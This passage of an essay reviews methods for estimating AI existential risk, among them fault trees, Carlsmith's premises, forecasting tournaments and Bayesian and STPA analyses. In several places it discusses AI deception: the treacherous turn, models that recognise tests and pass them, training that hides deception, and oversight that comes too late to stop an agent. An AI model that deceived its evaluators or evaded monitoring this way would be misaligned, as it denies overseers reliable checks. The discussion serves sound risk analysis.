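Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. They meant the tree partly as a tool for choosing interventions, so they added arrows from five possible measures to the events each might affect. The measures are setting up boards to review risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using other AIs to keep it in check. A measure can work much better on one branch than on another. Review boards, for instance, might stop a large project to build a seed AI but do little about a system that emerged from networks already in use. The arrows directly address the complaint that arguments about AI risk don't show where to intervene.

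Barrett and Baum labelled one gate in their fault tree "AND/OR?" because they did not know which kind it should be. It combines the failures of four types of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI, such as safe goals and goals that stay stable as it improves itself. Any one of these might be enough, in which case overall failure would require all four to fail (an AND gate). Or the AI might need all four, in which case a single failure would be enough to cause overall failure (an OR gate). If, for illustration, each measure independently had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure would be about 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Better estimates for each measure would do little to settle this disagreement, because it is about how the measures fit together.

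The tree also has two limits as an argument that AI could end humanity. First, Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that a superintelligence having a decisive advantage over people is not in itself a catastrophe. If permanent disempowerment also counts as one, that advantage might be close to the top event, and the right-hand side of the tree would need redrawing. Second, they assume that an AI with a decisive advantage could kill people, so the tree has no branches for how it would do so. Gary Marcus wanted that step explained, and RAND's requirements would fit there.

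### Two experts on one tree

A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, put numbers on the tree to compare Bostrom's views with those of Ben Goertzel, a more optimistic AI researcher. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks that an AI still less intelligent than people would lie badly and reveal its bad values early, which Baum and colleagues call the "sordid stumble". The two also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values and whether a superintelligence might arrive at acceptable values by itself.

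Baum and colleagues translated these positions into probabilities for three of the six conditions and set the other three to 1. They gave each position a weight based on how convincing they found it.

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
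| Catastrophe (the three multiplied) | 0.51 | 0.10 | |

With the weights, the result was about 0.25. Baum and colleagues say they made up the numbers, which are not Bostrom's or Goertzel's own estimates, with little effort and mainly for illustration. They also think 0.25 is probably too high, because the conditions they set to 1 include somebody building a seed AI, which is far from guaranteed.

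The table is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. The dispute over teaching good values changes the total by a factor of 2.25, while the dispute over deception, which sounds the most dramatic, changes it by a factor of only 1.2. The factor for deception is small partly because Baum and colleagues drew the tree so that deception affects only containment. But an AI that hid its values could also keep people from noticing that they had failed to make its goals safe. Deception would then be a common cause of failure on both main branches, and the treacherous turn would matter more than the table suggests.

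They did notice another link between the branches. Strict confinement makes it harder for an AI to escape, but it may also cut the AI off from human contact that would help it learn good values. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that confinement lowers the chance of escape from 0.5 to 0.4 but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 0.5 to 0.7. The product rises from 0.25 to 0.28, so confinement makes a catastrophe more likely, even though it looks like an improvement if only the containment branch is considered.

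Koessler and Schuett (2023) were less keen to use fault trees for AI. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, they reviewed techniques from other industries and selected ten, which did not include fault trees or event trees. They thought these might be too simplistic on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve economic, political and social factors as well as broken components. They do recommend bow tie analysis, which draws the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other, with the safeguards marked along the way. This is close to a simple fault tree joined to a simple event tree, so they seem to object mainly to relying on gates and component failures alone.

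### Where AI differs from a reactor

A fault tree works best when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, as they can for a valve, which has only a few. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that engineers can't do this for advanced AI, which has general abilities, works in open-ended surroundings and reaches its decisions in ways that people can't easily inspect. Nobody has a comparable list for a system that can write software, send emails and hire people.

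Lewis and colleagues noted that the gates in a fault tree handle partial failures poorly, such as a valve that leaks instead of sticking fully open or shut. Alignment may also come in degrees, so a basic event such as "the AI has a harmful aim" leaves out how harmful the aim is. Fault trees also have trouble with feedback, which drives the slow catastrophes that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and others describe. An ordinary fault tree has no loops, so the analyst has to break the feedback loop at some point or use a different kind of model.

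*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025 and written by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover that the spare is flat until it is needed. Safeguards are especially prone to hidden failures because people seldom use them. In AI, developers can set up tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and a model that does so has failed evidently. But if they then train the model to pass those tests, they may turn this into a hidden failure by teaching it to conceal its deception instead of giving it up.

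Reactor engineers deal with hidden failures by testing equipment regularly. If they test a shutdown system every month, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, and they can put that figure into the tree. This works because a relay behaves the same way during a test as in an emergency. An AI that can tell when people are testing it might behave differently, and in that case a long record of passed tests would be little help in estimating the probability to put in the tree.

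The engineer concludes that traditional methods of risk assessment mostly fail for the long-term effects of AI smarter than people, because there is no historical record or detailed causal model. The engineer therefore takes a figure of 5% to 10% for the chance of extinction from a survey of AI experts, and argues that a mature industry facing such a risk would stop work immediately. A refinery probably would stop if its own engineers had calculated that figure. But a survey of expert opinion does not identify which components would fail, so a critic who rejects the experts' reasoning has no particular step to check.

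A fault tree is least reliable when the threat is an opponent who adapts. Suppose an attacker has two routes into a system, each of which works 20% of the time. The defenders then make one route harder to use, so that it works only 2% of the time. If attackers choose between the routes at random, the average success rate falls from 20% to 11%. But an attacker who knows about the change will use the other route, and the rate stays at 20%. Failure rates that engineers measured on equipment with no aims of its own therefore do not apply to an AI that looks for the weakest point.

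WASH-1400 left sabotage out of its calculations because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence, and Lewis and colleagues agreed with that decision. A fault tree for a misaligned superintelligence has to include deliberate action, because the argument is about it. The analyst can still draw the gates, since even a clever attacker needs every event in at least one cut set to occur. But the probabilities at the bottom of the tree are harder to estimate than ordinary failure rates, because the analyst has to judge how often a safeguard would fail against something that has studied it and is trying to get past it.

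## Putting probabilities on the steps

Most published estimates of the risk from AI do not use a full fault tree. They use a single chain of steps and the multiplication rule for AND gates, which for three steps becomes:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The "given" parts are easy to neglect. Suppose that aligning AI is either hard or easy, and that both are equally likely. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, every step is 50% likely, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second becomes 82% likely. After both, the third becomes 89% likely. The correct total is nearly three times as high:

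0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.365

The steps in this example are linked, even though none causes the next, because each one is evidence about which kind of world we live in.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considered what he called APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He put a probability on each of six premises about the period up to 2070.

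| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
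| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premise 5 covers much of what Gary Marcus wanted explained. Carlsmith gave it only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less than the defeat of humanity, and people might respond effectively after such a shock. He was also unsure about premise 3. A system might look safe because it was deceiving its makers, but he thought this was a fairly specific kind of behaviour that developers would be looking for.

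In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so many people would treat the first two premises as nearly settled. Setting both to 100% and keeping his other four numbers the same also gives about 10%.

Carlsmith asked readers not to put too much weight on his numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also worried that the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already shared his concern.

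### Does dividing the question obscure the answer?

When Carlsmith posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster, which seemed like an awful lot of confidence. In the report's running totals, about 35 of those 95 percentage points come from the chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, and 31 from the chance that safe ones are not much harder to build. Only 8 come from the chance that people recover control after a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith was therefore not 95% confident that people could handle dangerous AI, and the systems behind the first 35 points might still be built after 2070.

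Other readers distrusted the method because they thought dividing the question into six steps would obscure the truth. One contrasted it with Nick Bostrom's approach of examining one key argument from every side, and could not think of any important work that had put numbers on six steps and trusted the result. Carlsmith replied that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* can easily be read as an argument with many steps, but because Bostrom put no probabilities on them, nobody can tell how likely he thought disaster was. Carlsmith wanted people to be able to say which step they disputed, and he doubted that many critics would accept all six of his numbers and reject only the multiplication. The reader then conceded that they had overestimated how much weight Carlsmith put on the numbers.

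I think that exchange is a good argument for writing the steps down, but not for the 5% itself. With the steps written down, we can ask a critic who thinks the total is much too low which of the six numbers to raise, or what route the list has missed.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the error these readers suspected the "multiple-stage fallacy." Someone splits an event into many stages, gives each one too low a probability, and ignores the ways the event could happen without all of them. People rarely feel comfortable giving a stage a probability as high as 98%, so adding stages tends to lower the overall estimate.

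One of his examples is an estimate that the statistician Nate Silver published in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him even odds at each:

0.5⁶ = 0.016, or about 2%

A commenter in the message-board thread *Nate Silver is Hari Seldon?* pointed out that choosing at random among the roughly 17 candidates would have given each a 6% chance, but thought 2% reasonable for a man with no political experience. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The even odds at every stage were more suspicious, because a candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and won early contests is usually the favourite in later ones. If Trump's chances at the six stages had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, his overall chance would have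 been 14%.

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had not been looking for a low answer. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building his model he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. He still recommends the approach because it makes people think through the steps and keeps them from assuming that a plan will go smoothly. Good forecasters also divide questions up, though one in the discussion of Carlsmith's report thought the longest chain they had ever used had four steps.

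The multiplication rule is always true, so the "fallacy" must lie in the probabilities or in the list of premises. Carlsmith knew about both problems. He rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so the match doesn't show what he would have estimated if he had started with three. He also acknowledged that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for example if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

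A little evidence suggests that the premises are linked in people's minds. Someone compared the probabilities the report's reviewers gave to the six premises and found that 13 of the 15 pairs were positively correlated. For instance, reviewers who thought alignment was hard also tended to think that the resulting problems would grow into a takeover. The sample is tiny, but we would expect this pattern if each reviewer applied a general view of how dangerous the world is to every step.

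### Too few stages, or too many routes

The opposite mistake, leaving out a necessary stage, amounts to giving it a probability of 100%. Carlsmith's estimate can be used to illustrate this missing-steps complaint in numbers. If he had gone straight from a trillion dollars of damage to existential catastrophe, without premise 5, his total would have been 13% instead of 5%. Merging premises therefore doesn't fix the multiple-stage fallacy, because a short list can hide how much has to go wrong.

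*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how listing alternative routes can also inflate a total. Suppose someone lists ten ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one happens is then 65%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been just under 10%. Most people are as reluctant to write 1% as they are to write 99%, so a long list of routes pushes the total up, just as a long list of stages pushes it down. If the routes share a requirement, they also aren't independent, and their chances can't be combined this way.

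### Steps to catastrophe or steps to survival

Suppose that a catastrophe requires eight steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it. The chance of catastrophe is:

0.8⁸ = 0.168, or about 17%

Suppose instead that *survival* requires eight steps, each also 80% likely given the ones before. Survival then has a 17% chance, and catastrophe 83%.

Someone might find 80% reasonable for every item on either list, but the two totals can't both be right. Anyone who accepts a 17% risk of catastrophe must put survival at 83%, so the eight survival steps must average about 98% each. If 98% seems far too high, either some number on the first list has to go up or some item on the second list isn't necessary for survival. Estimating both lists is the easiest check I know of on an estimate like Carlsmith's.

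Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Carlsmith's list is about avoiding a catastrophe, but Lifland would rather ask how humanity reaches a state in which existential catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thought Carlsmith's framing might lead everyone to underestimate the risk. A world that reaches 2070 without a catastrophe, but with the danger still growing, would count as a success in Carlsmith's calculation but not in Lifland's. Lifland compared his worry to one from Nate Soares, who finds it more natural to treat the risk as a set of alternatives, any one of which would be enough to cause ruin.

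Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also begin by asking what would have to go right, but they need only one thing to do so. In their four stories:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau)
- humanity bans the research that would make it so (a cultural plateau)
- powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity (alignment)
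- people reliably detect and disable any AI that has dangerous goals (oversight)

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The paper therefore multiplies their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as the paper's invented characters show.

| Chance that the story succeeds | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
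|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 66% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of *survival*, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. Both ratios come from the same two columns, so it helps to check which one an author is quoting.

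They think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because each survival story faces serious difficulties, and they conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below that. They also hope this framing will shift the burden of proof to sceptics, who would have to explain how humanity survives instead of just calling the stories of destruction speculative. It is fair to ask sceptics for this, but their failure to describe a safe path in detail is no stronger evidence than a proponent's failure to describe a deadly one.

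Soares would presumably say the four stories are less simple than they look. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, and a safeguard has to work throughout it. If oversight had a 99.9% chance of working in any one year, and the years were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Each story then depends on many steps going right, and survival starts to look like the second list of eight steps. But the years may not be independent, since a civilisation that had kept its AI systems under control for two centuries would probably have become good at it.

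Success in one story can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. Here successful oversight makes a cultural plateau less likely, an effect that anyone who estimates the four probabilities separately will miss.

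Uncertainty about the inputs themselves raises a different problem. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, gives 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI, but argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. That is informative, but it's a poor guide to how much to worry. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The risk is probably 1%, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 5.9%, and 5 percentage points of that come from the 50% case.

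### Why experts and forecasters disagree

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the risks facing humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on those risks, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Individual estimates differed far more, with the middle 90% of experts and superforecasters ranging from less than one in a million to 37%, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Few participants changed their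 minds, although they argued for months and there was money for the most persuasive.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so these figures don't show how common either view is.

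*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of the project, reports that neither side moved much towards the other. The participants looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The disagreement seemed to come more from different views about the long run and how the world usually works than from misunderstanding. The sceptics expected change to be slow and wanted strong evidence before believing otherwise.

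The two groups were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, for a wider set of very bad outcomes in the next thousand years that included large falls in population or well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) treats this as one of the most thought-provoking results. It suggests that the two sides disagree less about whether AI could go badly wrong than about how soon and how completely. A proponent arguing with such a sceptic should therefore spend less time on whether AI can be dangerous and more on why the catastrophe would come this century.

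By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, so neither group's record gives much reason to prefer its view of extinction. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Someone who made that mistake should probably expect powerful AI sooner, but this bears mainly on the first of Carlsmith's premises, because a forecaster who was badly wrong about the speed of progress could still be right that people will keep control.

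The institute now also runs a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, reported that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. The institute later corrected its presentation of one result, because the question had asked panellists to predict how others would judge the outcome, not how likely it was. In June 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists revised forecasts they had first made in the summer of 2025. A later round, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked for the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and separately for the chance of one that AI directly causes. A forecaster who gives a higher number for the second commits the conjunction fallacy. Otherwise, the difference between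 the two numbers shows how much of the danger the forecaster attributes to other causes.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting the risk as an academic exercise, but they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that nobody can justify these numbers. Forecasters could justify an estimate with past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of superintelligence. They could also use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI and governments will develop.

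Historical disasters help somewhat with the first problem. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about one every 50 years. Disasters that killed 10% were about ten times rarer, which implies a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. Technology did not directly cause most of these disasters, so AI being a new technology is not in itself a reason to expect one. However, the essay finds worrying similarities between AI and past causes of disaster, such as the ability to copy itself. The pattern can't be extended to extinction. If disasters that killed everyone were ten times rarer again, we would expect one about every 5,000 years, but our species has survived for roughly 300,000.

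Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's track record can't show how well they judge rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%, even for events that are one in a million. That forecaster greatly overestimates the risk of rare disasters, yet the two would score almost the same. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. A superforecaster's excellent record on elections and wars therefore can't show whether 0.38% is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting.

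They would rather have forecasts of things people can check, such as AI's effects on jobs, and policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But they also reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader of the essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer, in effect, that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to supply the evidence. That is a reasonable principle of government, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. The reader suggested looking for policies that would also make sense if the risk is high.

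Another reader objected that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a single overall probability doesn't contain that information. Forecasters may give a low number because they expect governments to act, and if a government then does less because the number is low, the forecast will be wrong. We can calculate the danger from asteroids if nobody does anything, but there is no such baseline for AI because companies already try to make their products controllable. Carlsmith's method is more useful here than a single total because a policy can be aimed at one premise, though someone still has to estimate how much the policy would lower that premise's probability and whether it would affect the others.

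Defenders of forecasting also point out that "negligible" is itself a vague estimate. One of them imagined a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. Both say in advance how they would react if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening and would then raise the risk to one in a thousand. The worrier thinks it 80% likely and would barely change the estimate. A government would learn more from these answers than from either total. But the sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a risk of one in a thousand after it, is already one in 100,000, ten times the risk that the sceptic started with. The defender seems not to have noticed this mistake, which nobody could have caught if the sceptic had just said "negligible".

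## Tying the steps to evidence from real systems

Joseph Carlsmith chose his six probabilities by judgement. Someone who thinks one of them is wrong can suggest another, but neither side can point to a measurement. A risk model is a set of causal paths from hazard to harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe each path is. Its builders try to base those estimates on tests, incidents and other records rather than on judgement alone.

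Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that estimates should be based on specific paths to harm, since people otherwise estimate whatever is easy to measure, and that estimates are needed to tell which path deserves the most attention. They also warn against treating a test score as a measure of risk. An AI system that can write malicious software harms nobody until someone uses the software against a target whose defences fail, so the score is only one input to a risk estimate.

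### From a test score to an amount of damage

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a procedure for building such models and tried it on cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the procedure into six steps.

1. *Choose the scenarios.* The modellers list types of attacker, target and method. Their own lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few plausible ones, favouring attacks that have happened before and attacks in which AI would help most.
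2. *Break each scenario into factors.* These are the number of groups that attempt the attack, how often each group tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is broken down further into the steps of the attack.
3. *Estimate the risk without AI*, using past incidents and expert review.
4. *Choose indicators of what AI can do.* These are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems.
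5. *Ask experts what each level of ability would change.* The experts imagine an AI system that can manage a benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimate each factor for attackers who have that system. They answer separately, discuss their answers and then revise them.
6. *Combine the estimates.* A computer picks a value for every factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible results.

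The fifth step joins the causal path to the measurements. Once the experts have done it, anyone can take a new system's benchmark score and look up the estimated risk. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

yearly damage = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

without AI: 10 × 5 × 0.04 × $2 million = $4 million

with AI: 12 × 6 × 0.06 × $2.5 million = $10.8 million

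No factor rises by more than half, but the damage is 2.7 times as high. Someone who looked at one factor at a time might conclude that AI made little difference.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine types of cyberattack. In seven of them, the estimated damage was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. In some scenarios AI mainly allowed more attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more harmful.

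The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios. To get more estimates, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible ones. The models' estimates of the risk added by AI were generally lower than the human experts' estimates. The result is therefore better evidence that AI was helping attackers than of how much it helped.

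The team also ran a small test of its review process. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. That reviewer was not approving whatever he received, but one person's responses are weak evidence that the other estimates are accurate.

Several of the simplifications would be more serious in a model of existential catastrophe. The modellers don't account for routes they have left out, and they mostly treat the factors as independent, although an attack that succeeds more often should attract more attackers. They also expect to underestimate the total where rare, enormous losses make up much of it. That flaw is minor in a model of cyberattacks, but an existential catastrophe is itself a rare, enormous loss. The third step also doesn't work in the usual way, because there is no rate at which people lose control of AI without AI. In the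 discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one of the modellers wrote that they were taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control.

### Letting one estimate change another

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain conditions, with arrows from each condition to the ones it influences. A table gives each condition's probability for every combination of the conditions that point to it. When someone learns that one condition holds, they can use the rules of probability to update the probabilities of the others.

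SaferAI also uses such a network to combine its estimates, so the two approaches differ mainly in what they model. SaferAI follows one kind of attack at a time, from the attacker's first attempt to the victim's losses. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) model the wider conditions that make attacks more or less dangerous, including defences. They want to know whether the risk has crossed a line at which a company should pause or a regulator should order an audit.

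The method is useful for loss of control because it shows how much a safety test is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system is hiding a harmful aim, and that a system with nothing to hide passes a certain test 95% of the time. If a system with a hidden aim would pass only 20% of the time, a pass is reassuring:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%

But if a system with a hidden aim can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, the same result means almost nothing:

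(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 9.5%

The arithmetic cannot supply the 20% or the 90%, and people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about exactly that number.

Bayesian networks have practical limits too. A condition with three yes-or-no influences needs a table of eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. SaferAI's approach is probably better for deciding which step of a known attack to block, while the broader network is better for seeing which probabilities new evidence should change.

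### Starting from the system instead of a story

Both approaches depend on somebody thinking of the right scenarios. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to reduce that dependence in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment is the family of methods, including fault trees, that engineers use for reactors and spacecraft. In the version for AI, assessors work through a list of the system's features: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they ask what harm could follow from the system doing something well or doing it badly.

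They then trace the path forward from the feature to the harm and backward from the harm to whatever would make it possible. They rate the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of exact figures, and write down their assumptions. A workbook turns the results into a report card for the system.

The bands are sensible, since nobody can defend the difference between a 3% and a 4% chance of something that has never happened, but they also hide real differences. A band from one in 1,000 to one in 100 includes both a risk of one in 900 and a risk eight times as high. Murray and colleagues praise the method as systematic but think it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. This could happen because the method looks for branches that nobody else has drawn.

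### A stop command that comes too late

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding unsafe interactions between controllers and the things they control. The analyst begins by listing the losses to avoid and the states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. For each command, the analyst asks how giving it, omitting it or giving it at the wrong time could be dangerous, and what might cause that to happen.

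Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply it to an imaginary AI company whose engineers write code with the help of an AI agent. The safety team can shut the agent down. One danger they identify is that the team gives the order after the agent has done the damage. This could happen even if every part of the system works. The monitor detects the problem, the team understands the warning and the off switch works, but the warning waits in a queue or the company's approval procedure takes too long. Carlucci and colleagues note that both Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's session only after it ends.

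A loss-of-control argument often includes the premise that people will fail to stop the system. A proponent could use this example to support that premise without assuming a cunning AI, as readers tend to do, because nobody in the example is outwitted. A critic could ask how long the delay is and whether the company could shorten it.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to find ways that safeguards might weaken in normal use. Staff might grant exceptions, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Because these are all responses to the same pressure to work faster, they can weaken every safeguard at once, which is another common-cause failure even though no part is defective.

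The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, offers a way to apply this thinking more widely. Any controller, whether a safety team or a parliament, must be able to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. Unlike a reactor, an AI system could interfere with any of these abilities, for example by tampering with logs or lobbying a regulator. Anyone who argues that humanity will lose control can say which of the four abilities fails, and for which controller.

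STPA produces no probabilities, and different analysts would draw different diagrams. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they can't tell whether any real company has the faults they describe. They also analyse a company's loss of control over its own code, which falls far short of humanity losing control over its future.

### What Europe requires, and what 22 experts could not settle

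The European Union already asks AI companies for work of this kind in its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act. It asks signatories that make the most advanced models to model and estimate four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to the definition quoted in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, modelling a risk means specifying the pathways by which it could materialise.

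A company that signs the Code has to write down at least some of the steps that critics say are missing. Those steps need not lead to extinction, though, and the definition does not mention numbers. The measure on risk modelling requires "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them.

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the findings of a workshop at which 22 experts discussed what such methods should be. There was some agreement that the field will need several different models instead of one, as climate science does. Most of the technical questions stayed open:

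- *Structure.* Nobody knows which type of diagram suits which risk. Ten factors have 45 pairs that might be connected, and most modellers simply assume that none of them are.
- *Coverage.* The scenarios that people choose may be a small part of all those possible, in which case the total is only a lower bound.
- *Evidence.* Benchmarks show whether a system can do something under test conditions. There is no accepted way to turn that into the chance of harm in the real world.
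- *Substitute experts.* Language models are cheap and always available, but they are the same kind of system as the ones whose risks they would be estimating.
- *Validation.* Insurers can check a model of flooding against past floods, but nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe in this way.

The participants also disagreed about how often to update the models, and discussed at length who should build them and who should audit them.

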